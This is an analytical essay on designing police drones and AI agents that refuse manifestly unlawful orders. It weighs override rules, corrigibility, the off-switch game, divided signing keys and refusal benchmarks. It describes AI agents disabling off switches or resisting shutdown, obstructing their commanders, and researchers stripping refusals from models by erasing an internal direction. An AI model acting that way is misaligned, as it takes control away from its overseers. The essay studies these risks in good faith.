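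These runs tested the logic, but a real battlefield would also test the design's assumption that the robot can tell fighters from civilians and accurately estimate its own certainty. The researchers also invented the figures for weapon effects and acceptable harm. In their table, a target of the highest importance justified even high collateral damage, so whoever rates the targets has considerable control over what the governor permits.

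On the square, the system would encode the city's rule against firing without independent evidence of a threat to life as a prohibition, and the commander's order as an obligation. The governor checks prohibitions first, so the order fails regardless of how he words it or how important he says the targets are. The governor also evaluates only the shot, regardless of the orders that led to it, so it would stop a massacre that the commander had divided into four innocent-looking orders.

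It would not stop the blockade of water, because no shot is fired. Arkin told Robohub that he believed the same framework could work for service robots, and that his group had already developed a version for health care. The designer of an AI agent that selects people for arrest would first have to decide which of the agent's acts corresponds to firing a shot. That act could plausibly be issuing the warrant, though a check on single warrants would miss a pattern of political arrests.

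A second component, the responsibility advisor, shows people what they are responsible for. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) ask whether an armed robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They answer with "an unequivocal yes", but still want a person to bear the blame for whatever the robot does. Before a mission, the advisor checks that the operator has authority and up-to-date training, then displays every obligation to use force, one at a time and in plain words. The operator must accept each one, review any prohibitions that have changed since training, and type their name to accept responsibility. The people who wrote the constraints and those who translated them into code are responsible for their part.

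The group had implemented only part of the advisor. To test it, an experimenter played a new user in two scenarios, the cemetery and a re-enactment of video footage in which a helicopter pilot was told to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. Further experiments were needed to find out whether such warnings make operators follow the law more closely. It is unclear what the US Defense Department did with the work. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that you hand in such a project "and get little or no feedback".

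### Tests for accepting a command

A machine can also examine an order when it arrives, well before it aims at anyone. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz (2015) proposed five tests that a robot should apply before it accepts a command, which Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, set out as follows:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do what the person wants?
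2. Capacity: is it physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now, given its other goals?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing it violate a norm?

The order to clear the square passes the first four tests. The drones know how to fire, they have ammunition, nothing more urgent is happening, and the commander is entitled to direct them. Only the fifth test stops the order, and the designer has to decide what that test contains. The fourth test would still catch orders from a hacker or an officer from another force. It would not have stopped the order at Kafr Qasim, because Malinki was Dahan's commander.

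The sequence of tests also affects what the commander learns. Suppose the drones' batteries are low when he gives the order. If a drone tests its capacity first and stops when it fails, it will report only a lack of capacity, and he will have the batteries changed and try again. Nobody will find out that he ordered a massacre until the drones are ready to carry it out. An automated enforcer should therefore run the legal test even after it fails the capacity test.

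Briggs and Scheutz's own demonstration showed another weakness, which is that a robot may abandon a refusal because of an assurance it cannot verify. A small humanoid robot declined to walk off the edge of a table because it was unsafe, then walked off when a person promised to catch it. The person did catch it, but the robot had no way of knowing that would happen. A commander who assures his drones that everyone on the square is armed is likewise asking them to rely on his word, which is why the city's rule requires evidence apart from the order.

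Other researchers have gone further and designed "rebel agents". Coman and Muñoz-Avila, whom Slavkovik and colleagues quote, define these as agents that may refuse a goal or part of a plan that conflicts with their own motivation. Slavkovik and colleagues prefer the term "non-compliance", which covers refusing an explicit command on any ground. This term suits enforcers better, because a police force has no reason to want drones with their own motivations, and a commander could hardly plan operations with them. The public needs a machine that refuses on grounds that someone with the proper authority chose beforehand.

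### Four stages and three refusals

Grimal and Pollard give the machine much more to judge. Their procedure for military orders has four stages:

1. The machine authenticates the order.
2. It checks whether the target is a legitimate military one, whether the attack would be proportionate, and whether the attacker has taken every practicable precaution to limit civilian harm.
3. It compares the order with the customs of war, human rights law, other treaties and military doctrine.
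4. It carries out the order or refuses it.

The second and third stages run in a continuous loop, so the machine may accept an order and refuse to complete it a minute later. In police work too, if a gunman drops his rifle after a commander has lawfully ordered a drone to fire, firing is no longer lawful.

Grimal and Pollard distinguish three kinds of refusal. In a passive refusal, the machine tells the order-giver what is wrong and lets him give a similar order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order at once but remains open to similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and sets up safeguards against any more like it.

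In one of their scenarios, a machine is ordered to obtain information from enemy fighters "by any means necessary". It should ask what this means and, if nobody can clarify, read the order as limited to lawful means and refuse to torture. They also suggest that such checks might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, by detecting the aircraft's identification signal. They would let the machine skip the third stage in a fast air battle, when there may not be time for full legal analysis.

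On the square, the order passes authentication because it really comes from the commander. The second stage, which looks for a military target, must be changed before police can use it. A city at peace has no military targets, so a drone applying that test would refuse to shoot even a hostage-taker. When the second stage applies the city's rule instead, the drones find no evidence that anyone is about to kill and go straight to refusing the order.

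A passive refusal would protect the crowd poorly. Grimal and Pollard recommend it for nuclear launch, as a word of caution to a commander who still makes the decision, but the police commander has already decided and will repeat the order. After an active refusal, the drones assess each new order afresh. The commander may then try other descriptions of the crowd until the drones accept one, so they should keep a record of his attempts. A preventative refusal would end the attempts, but only if the drones can tell which orders are similar. If they block all further orders to fire on the square, they will also refuse to fire on a real gunman who arrives ten minutes later. An active refusal with a strict demand for independent evidence seems the best choice here.

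Designers must also decide where in the chain of command to put the check. Grimal and Pollard think it is most useful near the top, because once an order has gone out to several launch sites, one crew may disobey while another fires. For the police fleet, a single check on the central server would be easier to maintain, but an official who gained control of the server could disable it for every drone at once. If each drone had its own check, the official would have to change every drone, which would take longer and involve more people. A fleet can have both a central check and one in each drone.

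### When to check, and what to learn

Slavkovik and colleagues describe the life cycle of a command that a machine may refuse. The machine first considers whether the task is feasible, then whether it is safe, whether it violates a legal or ethical norm, and whether it would disrupt something more important. It then accepts the command or refuses with reasons. A human may override some refusals, which starts another round of deliberation. Their examples include a robot guide dog that won't lead its owner in front of a speeding car and a cleaning robot that leaves a spill for the robot scheduled to clean it.

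They insist on reasons more strongly than earlier work on rebellious machines did, and they require a justification to show both why the machine refused and why no other decision was possible. The drones could do this in one line, by saying that apart from the order, they have no evidence of a threat to life. An honest commander can respond by finding that evidence. The explanation could also help a dishonest commander work out what to fake, but he could have learned that from the published rule.

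Slavkovik and colleagues then sketch three ways to build such a machine. A deliberately non-compliant machine refuses every command in a predefined set, which designers may define by the task, the context or the person asking. Like any closed list, this makes refusals easy to justify but misses whatever lies outside the set. A predictably non-compliant machine runs the full series of checks only when something crosses a threshold, such as a sign of a legal problem or a low battery. This saves computation but risks missing a criminal order that doesn't cross the threshold. For lethal force, the saving doesn't justify that risk, and every order to fire should go through the full series of checks.

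Their third design, learnt non-compliance, starts by checking a random selection of commands and uses the results to learn which tasks, contexts and users call for a check in future. This might work for a household robot that often receives bad commands, but it fails when unlawful orders are rare. If the fleet that receives 100,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, checks one in a hundred at random, it has about a 90 per cent chance of checking none of the unlawful ones. It would then learn that commanders can be trusted. A machine therefore has to learn refusal from cases that people collect or invent for training.

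### Refusal through training

Developers build a capacity to refuse into language models on a large scale. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which gives it information about laws and massacres but no dependable tendency to refuse anything. They then train it on sample requests with the answers they want, some of which are refusals. In a further stage, people, or another model using written principles, compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Some developers also train a model to reason through a written policy before it answers.

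This training changes the numbers inside the model. There may be hundreds of billions of them, and none is a rule about crowds. The resulting tendency to refuse can extend to requests that nobody wrote down. A well-trained model might refuse to plan the blockade of water, or detect that three harmless lists together form a plan to arrest the opposition. Arkin's governor would have no constraint to apply in either case. But nobody can list everything the model will refuse, and it may refuse an order but accept the same order in different words. Its written reasons are useful evidence, but they don't always reflect what produced the answer.

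Arkin and colleagues rejected this kind of learning for the ethical parts of their system. They allowed changes to the constraints only between missions and in a form the operator could inspect, partly because it is hard to hold operators responsible for a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. The governor always produces the same result from the same evidence, and an inspector can read all its constraints and, after a refusal, see which one applied.

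That advantage is smaller than it looks, because the governor's decisions also depend on the accuracy of its evidence. The formula for the cultural landmark is clear, but today a learned vision system would almost certainly have to recognise the landmark. If that system mistakes a phone for a pistol, the governor will apply the right rule to the wrong facts. Inspectors can still examine the two parts separately and find out whether a wrongful refusal came from a bad rule or a recognition error. This is much harder with a language model that reads the order, interprets the video and decides whether to refuse.

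A separate check can itself be a trained model. Several AI companies run a second model that screens the requests to their chatbots and the chatbots' answers. The company can replace this model without retraining the chatbot, and a trick that works on one may not work on the other. But an inspector can't read the second model's rule either, so separation alone does not much help a commander predict what the system will refuse.

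Training also gives no protection against someone who has a copy of the model and wants to remove its refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models and found that refusal depended largely on one pattern of internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. A ruler's engineers could do the same to a fleet, or delete a governor. A separate check can at least run on its own hardware, and the city can give control of it to somebody outside the police.

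This is another reason to let only the written rule stop a drone's shot and to use a language model to warn the human operator. The model's false alarms would take a few minutes of the operator's time but wouldn't ground the fleet.

### A mission plan that the machine enforces

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting legal checks of this kind outside the AI agent. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture would apply to companies, governments and armed forces. A register would link each autonomous military system to the defence organisation and name an accountable officer. Officers would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair its paragraphs with machine-executable rules, each stating a condition, an act it permits or forbids, and whom to notify.

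A component called the legal interlock checks each act against these rules and the rules of engagement before the system carries it out. It can allow the act, deny it or pass the decision to a named commander. In a physical machine, dedicated hardware enforces the result. For chosen classes of attack, several officers' separate interlocks must all allow the attack, so that one hacked component cannot authorise force. If the link to headquarters fails, the hardware keeps applying the rules, and the machine's authority ends at the area and time limits in its plan. The machine can also lose its authority if the AI model is changed after the model's legal review.

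Blycha and colleagues use a fictional search-and-rescue drone in alpine terrain as their worked example. Four rules are on a chip in the aircraft, and two more are on a remote control system. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

Most of this is meant to keep the machine within its orders, not to make it refuse criminal ones. If the approved plan for the square is to clear it with live fire, the interlock will allow the shots because they are within the plan. A legal officer may object during the review, or one of several officers may withhold approval, but in either case the refusal comes from a human. The architecture can also apply the legislation in force at the time of the act, but then the president's noon decree would take effect by five o'clock. The hardware is still a good place for the city's rule, as long as neither the commander nor the president can rewrite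 the rule by approving a new plan.

### What the machine does when it refuses

A drone that refuses to fire must do something else, and the mildest option is to ask for confirmation. This catches careless orders, and it can also keep a commander from protecting himself by only hinting at what he wants, as Malinki claimed Shadmi did. The machine could ask whether it should shoot people who threaten nobody, require a plain yes or no, and record the answer, much as Arkin's advisor makes an operator accept each obligation separately. Some commanders would hesitate to leave that record, but others would not, so confirmation must never be enough to release the weapon.

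The next step is to hold fire. The crowd may seize the drones if they land on the square, but they continue to threaten the crowd if they hover overhead. The commander might also order them to point out protesters for police marksmen. The city's rule covers only the drones' own shots, so it would need a second sentence forbidding them to help others fire where they may not fire themselves. The drones should still land when somebody tells them to, whatever other orders they refuse.

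Reporting brings in someone outside the dispute. Arkin and colleagues want the system to notify military lawyers and international authorities when an operator overrides a prohibition, hoping this will make the operator reconsider. Reporting a refusal would be just as useful. If the drones on the square refuse an order to fire, the report should go to a prosecutor or judge, since the commander's superiors may have given him the order. He must not be able to block the report, so the drones need to store it and send it later if he cuts the connection. Frequent wrongful refusals would overwhelm the prosecutor with reports, and some reports would reveal police plans. Even so, a report harms nobody directly, and an outsider can investigate while the drones hold fire.

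Obstruction means trying to stop others from carrying out the order. A drone might warn the crowd through a loudspeaker, jam the police radios or fly between the marksmen and the protesters. Preventative refusal comes close to this because it blocks future orders as well as the present one. Grimal and Pollard would also let a supervising machine prevent a human subordinate from committing torture. In a footnote they imagine machines serving as military police, which would need rules on how much force to use when arresting soldiers on their own side.

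Most designs for machines stop at refusing, explaining and reporting, although people have sometimes been right to obstruct. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between American soldiers and fleeing villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. Rule 154 requires a soldier to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, but it doesn't require him to fight his comrades. More importantly, wrongly obstructing is much more dangerous than wrongly refusing. When a drone wrongly holds fire, officers can often do the job another way, but a drone that wrongly obstructs them may get them killed. In the fleet where only about 9 per cent of refusals were correct, drones that obstructed whenever they now refuse would disrupt lawful police work about ten times out of eleven.

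A machine that could obstruct a determined commander would also be dangerous. It would have to anticipate his next move and prevent him from switching it off, which corrigibility rules out. Anyone who could deceive or reprogram it would control a force that would act against the police. If an enemy tricks drones that can only refuse, the city loses the use of its fleet for a day. The city should accept that limit, even though it means that if the commander sends in men with rifles instead, the drones will only hover over the square, hold fire and report to the prosecutor.

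## Deciding who may override a refusal

An override is a decision by an authorised person or body that makes the machine carry out an order it has refused. The drones above the square have refused the commander's order to fire and filed a report for the prosecutor. If the commander can override the refusal himself, it only delays him by ten seconds, and the people on the square have no protection against him. But if nobody can override it, nobody can correct the machine in time when it mistakes a real gunman for a harmless man.

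### Four places to put the override

The quickest arrangement is to let the person who gave the order override the refusal. In a hostage rescue, the commander can then release a wrongly blocked shot within seconds. But like a request for confirmation, this doesn't stop a commander who meant the unlawful order.

The city could instead require two officers to approve an override. In American nuclear missile crews, two officers must turn their keys together to launch. That protects against one officer going mad, but not against the president, who needs nobody's consent to order a launch. The crew checks that the order is authentic and leaves its lawfulness to others. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for this work, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and ended his career. A second officer protects the people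 on the square only if she judges the order's content and doesn't depend on the first officer for promotion. If Malinki's testimony about Kafr Qasim is true, a two-officer rule would not have stopped the order, because he and Shadmi agreed on it.

An independent body, such as a court, is harder for the commander to influence. Lawfare's workshop proceedings list "multiple independent veto points" among the tools that stop unlawful government action before it happens, which lawsuits and prosecutions come too late to do. A court is also slower. Judges in many countries already answer urgent warrant requests by telephone at night, but even a quick judge needs some minutes to look at the evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI agent would lose much of its efficiency if it had to consult human lawyers over every legal question. But here the judge would see only the refused orders, about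 110 in 100,000 in the fleet described earlier.

Some kinds of coercion can begin before a judge approves them. American law lets the attorney general begin emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent and seek a court's approval within seven days. A judge who disagrees can end the surveillance. A judge could also free someone whom an AI agent had selected for arrest, but could not reverse a shooting.

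If nobody may override a refusal, neither the commander nor his superiors can overcome it by confirming the order. When the machine refuses by mistake, the only remedy is to send people to do the job.

### What an approval is worth

The earlier calculation about government lawyers applies to anyone who can override a refusal. Suppose the machine estimates a 50 per cent probability that an order is unlawful. If a ruler always overrides refusals, his approval carries no information about whether the order is lawful, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. If the order instead goes to a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of lawful orders and 5 per cent of unlawful ones, her approval lowers the probability to 5 per cent. Of 200 such orders, half of them unlawful, she would approve 95 lawful ones and 5 unlawful ones.

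We can compare the arrangements by applying the same invented reviewer to the fleet that receives 100,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful. On average, the fleet refuses 9.5 of the unlawful orders and about 100 of the lawful ones.

| Who may override | Unlawful orders released, of 9.5 refused | Lawful orders still blocked, of 100 refused | Likely time to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order-giver, if he always overrides | 9.5 | 0 | Seconds |
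| Two officers, if the second always agrees | 9.5 | 0 | Under a minute |
| Two officers, if the second judges as well as the reviewer | About 0.5 | 5 | Minutes |
| An independent reviewer | About 0.5 | 5 | Minutes to hours |
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | No decision |

The reviewer overturns most of the mistaken refusals that would otherwise lead officers to demand a bypass. Only 9 per cent of refusals are correct before her review, compared with nine of the 14 that still stand after it.

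But her accuracy may not last. She approves nearly nine in ten of the refused orders that reach her, and people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading carefully. A ruler who chooses the reviewers can also make the figures worse, so it is better to draw reviewers at random, like the panel of judges mentioned earlier. The city could mix invented criminal orders into her work to see whether she still catches them.

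Even a good reviewer's approval may not be enough to override a refusal of the worst orders. In the earlier example, the machine refused to fire on a crowd if the probability that the order was unlawful exceeded 0.1 per cent. One approval leaves that probability at 5 per cent. A second approval from an equally good reviewer lowers it to about 0.3 per cent, provided she hasn't seen the first reviewer's answer, but that is still too high. These figures assume a starting probability of 50 per cent, which doesn't apply on the square. If the machine starts from 99 per cent, one approval leaves the probability at about 84 per cent, and the most likely explanation for the approval is that something is wrong with the reviewer.

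This is an argument for having no override at all on the city's one-sentence rule for the drones. The rule still allows some flexibility, because it depends on evidence of a threat apart from the order itself, and people can supply that evidence. If a paramedic's camera shows a man on a roof aiming a rifle, and someone outside the chain of command confirms the picture, the drones may fire at him. This corrects a factual error rather than overriding the refusal. Somebody will occasionally fake such a picture, so the confirmation has to come from outside the police, but a faked picture of one gunman wouldn't allow the drones to fire on several hundred other people.

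### Harm to other people

Wrongly overriding some refusals can do more damage than overriding others, so the same override rules need not apply to all of them. Slavkovik and colleagues allowed for overrides in their life cycle for refusable commands, and also sorted the grounds for refusal by whether the user should be able to insist.

| Why the machine refuses | May the user override? |
| --- | --- |
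| It cannot do the task | No |
| The task is dangerous to the user | Yes |
| The task is dangerous to the surroundings, including people nearby | No |
| The task would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient | In an emergency |

If an armed force adopted this table unchanged, a commander could override a machine's refusal to carry out an illegal order. That rule makes more sense for the machines the table was written for. In one example, a passenger who needs to reach a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, and forces it to comply when it refuses. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so they think a person should be able to make a machine break a norm if he does so knowingly and accepts liability. He must show that he has the authority, and if the machine's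 objection is legal or moral, he must also argue the point with it. They don't let him override a refusal based on danger to others, because those people, such as workers standing near an industrial robot, have not agreed to the risk and cannot call it off.

The order to clear the square is both illegal and dangerous to others. The commander can override the drones if they report only that it is illegal, but not if they report the danger. A designer who used this table would have to give the prohibition precedence whenever both grounds apply. But taken literally, the prohibition also blocks every lawful shot, since shooting a hostage-taker is dangerous to him and perhaps to the hostage. It needs the same exception for threats to life as the city's rule.

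The ordering suits an AI agent that selects people for arrest even less. A warrant for an opposition leader is illegal but puts nobody in physical danger, so the police chief could override the agent's refusal by accepting liability. He risks little if the state pays the damages, and a president with immunity from prosecution risks nothing. Yet the opposition leader has not agreed to her arrest, just as the workers did not agree to be hit by a robot arm.

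Slavkovik and colleagues' reason for protecting bystanders is better than the category they attach it to. For an enforcer, the useful distinction is whether the harm falls on someone other than the person overriding the refusal. A commander can reasonably overrule a drone that won't land in a no-parking zone. Refusals to arrest, search or evict someone should go to an independent reviewer, as there is usually time for a review. Refusals to carry out the few acts in the fixed core, such as shooting people who threaten nobody, should be reversible only through the slow amendment procedure.

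### The off switch

An override makes a machine carry out an order it has refused. The machine also needs to be corrigible, meaning that its controllers can stop it and change it, even when its refusals are right, because they can't know in advance that all of them will be.

A simple drone won't resist shutdown, because its software has no plans that a shutdown would spoil. But an AI agent that works towards a goal for days can't reach that goal once it is switched off. If it plans well, avoiding shutdown may become part of its plan, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to modify such an agent's goal so that it would accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best, the agent ended up indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

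Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took another route. Their robot tries to do what is valuable for a human but isn't certain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her is U. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Its incentive to leave the switch in her hands is

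Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the better of its two alternatives. When Δ is positive, waiting is the best option.

Suppose a drone's software estimates a 60 per cent chance that a man is about to kill someone, in which case shooting him is worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that he is harmless, in which case it is worth −10. Firing at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. A human who can always tell which kind of man he is will allow the shot only if he is about to kill, so waiting for her decision is worth 6 and Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1 and Δ is 1 − 2 = −1. If she approves every shot, waiting is worth 2, the same as firing at once, so she gives the machine no reason to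 wait, like the ruler who always overrides.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a rational human, who allows an action exactly when it is good for her, never gives the robot a reason to bypass her. If the robot is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad, waiting for her decision is strictly better. When the human can make mistakes, as real people do, the result depends on how her reliability compares with the robot's certainty. In the example, she has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time. If the software were 95 per cent sure of the gunman, she would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if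 it is too certain of what she wants and knows her to be irrational.

Making the machine doubt everything won't solve the problem, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model also makes the human's decision the only source of information about the value of the action. Drones with cameras have other sources, and the researchers note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

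For an enforcer, the game's most important assumption is that the robot serves the interests of the human who holds the switch. If that human is a police commander who values an empty square above the lives of the people on it, a robot that has learned this will clear the square for her, and its performance will be good by the game's standard.

The value would have to include the interests of the people on the square. Some participants in a workshop reported by Lawfare had a similar legal idea, that AI systems would owe duties to parties as broad as the general public or even the constitution. Once those interests count, the commander resembles the toddler or something worse, since he may be more eager to approve a shot the more harm it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for the human's decision can't be the best option if, on average, the human becomes less likely to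 allow an action as its value rises. The robot will then switch itself off if it expects the action to do harm, which is what the people on the square need, but it will go ahead without asking if it expects the action to do good. A drone that has stopped trusting its commander would therefore fire whenever its own software recommended it.

### Free to stop but not to start

The usual remedy is to let the machine stop at any time on its own judgement but require permission before it acts. In the off-switch game, this means it can only wait or switch itself off, so if it assesses a commander as untrustworthy, the worst outcome is a grounded drone.

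There are good reasons to treat acting and refusing so differently. As with obstruction, a wrong act by the machine is usually harder to repair than a wrong refusal. If training has left the machine with a strange idea of justice, limiting it to refusal also limits the damage to work it fails to do. People can also keep the power to shut it down, because shutdown doesn't conflict with a refusal to act.

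Stopping is sometimes dangerous. An air-defence battery that stops working lets missiles through, and an AI agent that stops running a prison may leave inmates locked in their cells during a fire. The designer therefore has to specify what each machine does when it stops. The prison agent, for example, might give the guards control of the doors.

A refusal by a whole fleet can also decide who governs. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament by decree. The constitutional court found that he had broken the constitution, and parliament declared his vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, acting president. For almost two weeks both men claimed the presidency. Most of the army stayed out of the dispute until the night of 3 October. Armed supporters of parliament had attacked the television centre, and Yeltsin went to the defence ministry to demand action. The next morning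 tanks shelled the parliament building.

Suppose both men had been giving orders to one fleet of drones. If the fleet had refused Yeltsin's orders, it would in effect have made Rutskoi president. If it had refused Rutskoi's, it would have upheld a decree that the court had rejected. Refusing both would have handed victory to the side with more armed men, so that would not have been neutral either. Human officers faced the same choices, but they hesitated, argued and moved at different times, which left room to negotiate. Drones running identical software would all have made the same choice at once, settling the matter immediately.

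A narrow trigger reduces this problem. The city's rule forbids shooting people who threaten nobody, whichever government gives the order, so the drones can apply it without determining who the lawful president is. The rule doesn't settle whom they should obey when both sides have gunmen. A legislature could name in advance the court whose ruling decides who the controller is, although that court may be slow or captured. It could also divide the machines among authorities that no single person commands, so that neither side can win just because one fleet obeys or refuses.

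### What two companies ask of their models

Two large AI companies have published documents with similar guidance for language models: refuse to help with the worst abuses of power, but accept human control over themselves. Neither document is about armed drones, but an AI agent that selects people for arrest might well run on one of these models.

In its January 2026 constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude to refuse in the same way to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military or economic control is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the instructions or arguments.

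Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. The model may object and decline to take part, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining. If someone steals the model, or Anthropic's own official processes engage in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive, but still not resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic sets these limits because imperfect training might give a model bad values without its knowing, and the model might then be quite sure that its overseers were in the wrong.

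OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) ranks instructions by authority, with "root" rules at the top, followed by OpenAI's system messages, outside developers and users. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation, and when two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Among its red lines, OpenAI states that its models should never facilitate war crimes, crimes against humanity, persecution or mass surveillance, and that it will not allow their use for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI also rules out self-preservation and evading shutdown as aims of the model's own.

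OpenAI's red lines are largely promises about what the company will permit. They appear in an overview written mainly for human readers, before the direct instructions to the model. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec's preamble should help resolve doubts about how the rules apply. Anthropic more directly instructs its model to refuse Anthropic too. The model would at first refuse an official who had taken control of Anthropic, but he could then retrain it, and it is supposed not to resist.

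The documents also cover different models. Anthropic's applies to its mainline, generally available Claude models, and the company says that some models for specialised uses, which could include a version built for a security agency, don't fully fit it. OpenAI's covers the models behind its products, including those it offers to outside developers, and its red lines apply "across all deployments". But OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification. A city that wants a model for police work would therefore need to ask which document applies to the version it is buying, and whether that version follows it.

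### Control over retraining

Both companies can rewrite their documents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision that dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and how models present their own limits, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list another dated 29 October 2026. The August changes were harmless, but anyone able to change a machine's rules could use the same procedure to make harmful changes.

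If the commander can't override the fleet's drones on Tuesday but the police ministry can install new software on Wednesday, the ministry has an override that takes a day. This override is more powerful than a button on a console, because it removes all future refusals at once and may leave no refused order for a prosecutor to examine. Drones that resist new software would prevent this, but the city would then be stuck with every mistake in the old software. The remaining remedy is to divide the power to change the software, as mentioned earlier.

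Divided control would work like the two keys of a missile crew, but with the keys held by people who don't answer to the same superior. A drone would load a new rule about firing only if the file carried the digital signatures of, say, the police ministry, a court and a parliamentary committee led by the opposition. Each signature lets the drone check that one key-holder approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. A public notice and a waiting period would give others time to object. The United States set a precedent for such locks in the 1960s, when it began fitting nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks so that the soldiers who had the weapons could not use them without a code from higher command.

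The lock has to cover the drones' vision software as well as the written rule. The drones apply the rule to what their cameras show, so an update that made the vision software identify a rifle in every raised hand would permit a massacre without changing the rule's wording. Changes to the vision software therefore need the same signatures as changes to the rule, which will slow ordinary repairs. The police can remain in charge of maps, radios and flight controls.

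Requiring more signatures protects better against improper changes but makes it harder to repair faults. Suppose each of three key-holders would give in to an improper demand 20 per cent of the time and is available for an urgent repair 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If all three must sign, improper changes succeed 0.8 per cent of the time, but urgent repairs can go ahead only 86 per cent of the time. If any two are enough, those figures rise to about 10 per cent and more than 99 per cent. Both calculations fail if one president appoints all three key-holders, because they will then tend to give in together.

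Any one key-holder might also be able to ground the fleet when it behaves strangely, but the grounding should end within a day or two, since a minister could otherwise abuse this power during a coup.

A supplier can hold one of the keys needed for an override, or at least watch what the other keyholders do. OpenAI describes the second kind of arrangement with the US government, in which its engineers help with deployment and its safety researchers stay involved. These employees might notice an attempt to remove refusals and could complain or resign. They could prevent it only if the machine required their signature, but then a private company, perhaps a foreign one, could block an elected government's decisions about its own police.

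Dividing the override keys among several holders does not stop a ruler from modifying or replacing the drones. If he possesses them and has enough time, his engineers can swap out the chip that checks the signatures. He can also buy another fleet without that chip if he has enough money.

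## Testing refusal before deployment

Locking the fleet's software protects the people on the square only if the software already refuses the right orders, so the city has to test this before the drones go into service. It needs to measure both wrongful obedience and wrongful refusal, because drones could avoid the first by refusing every order and the second by obeying every order. It also needs to check whether the results change when the commander is in a hurry, claims special permission or rewords his order, since a commander who wants the square cleared may do all of these.

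The closest published experiments test language models, not armed drones. They are most relevant to an AI agent that selects people for arrest and to the language model that warns the fleet's human operator. They are less useful to the city for assessing the written rule that stops a drone's shot, because most errors there will come from the vision software.

### Questions about war crimes

The simplest test is to ask a model for help with a crime and see whether it declines. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 prompts requesting violations of the Red Cross's 161 rules of customary humanitarian law. The prompts included requests for ways to disguise fighters as civilians and to force medical staff to fight on the front line. The researchers gave each prompt, without follow-up, to eight chat models from late 2024 and early 2025. Three other language models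 then voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini refused about 99 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 95 per cent, and the Qwen and Llama models about 93 per cent. Mistral Large refused the fewest, at 88.8 per cent, and answered 36 of the prompts. The models were less likely to refuse when a prompt used technical language or asked for computer code.

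Mavi and colleagues also counted how often each model explained its refusal. The share ranged from 8 per cent of prompts for o3-mini to 80 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it rose for every model when the researchers added an instruction listing acts forbidden by humanitarian and human rights law. Explanations matter because an honest commander can't tell from "I can't help with that" whether he has ordered a crime or worded a lawful order in a way that triggered a refusal.

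These are good results for the plainest cases, but the prompts more or less named the crime, whereas a commander might disguise it by labeling a minibus full of families a hostile vehicle. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes the related criticism that the study's focus on refusing explicit violations may not be enough to judge legal risk, because real conflicts also involve many unclear cases. For a requirement limited to manifestly unlawful orders, disguised cases matter more than unclear ones.

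### When a refusal counts as a failure

A test can also look for the opposite error, refusing when a lawful answer exists. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counted every refusal as a failure because each of its 519 multiple-choice questions had a lawful answer. Language models drafted the questions from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and people checked them. In one question, a unit expects an attack to kill 15 civilians, and the right answer is that the usual limits of proportionality and precaution apply.

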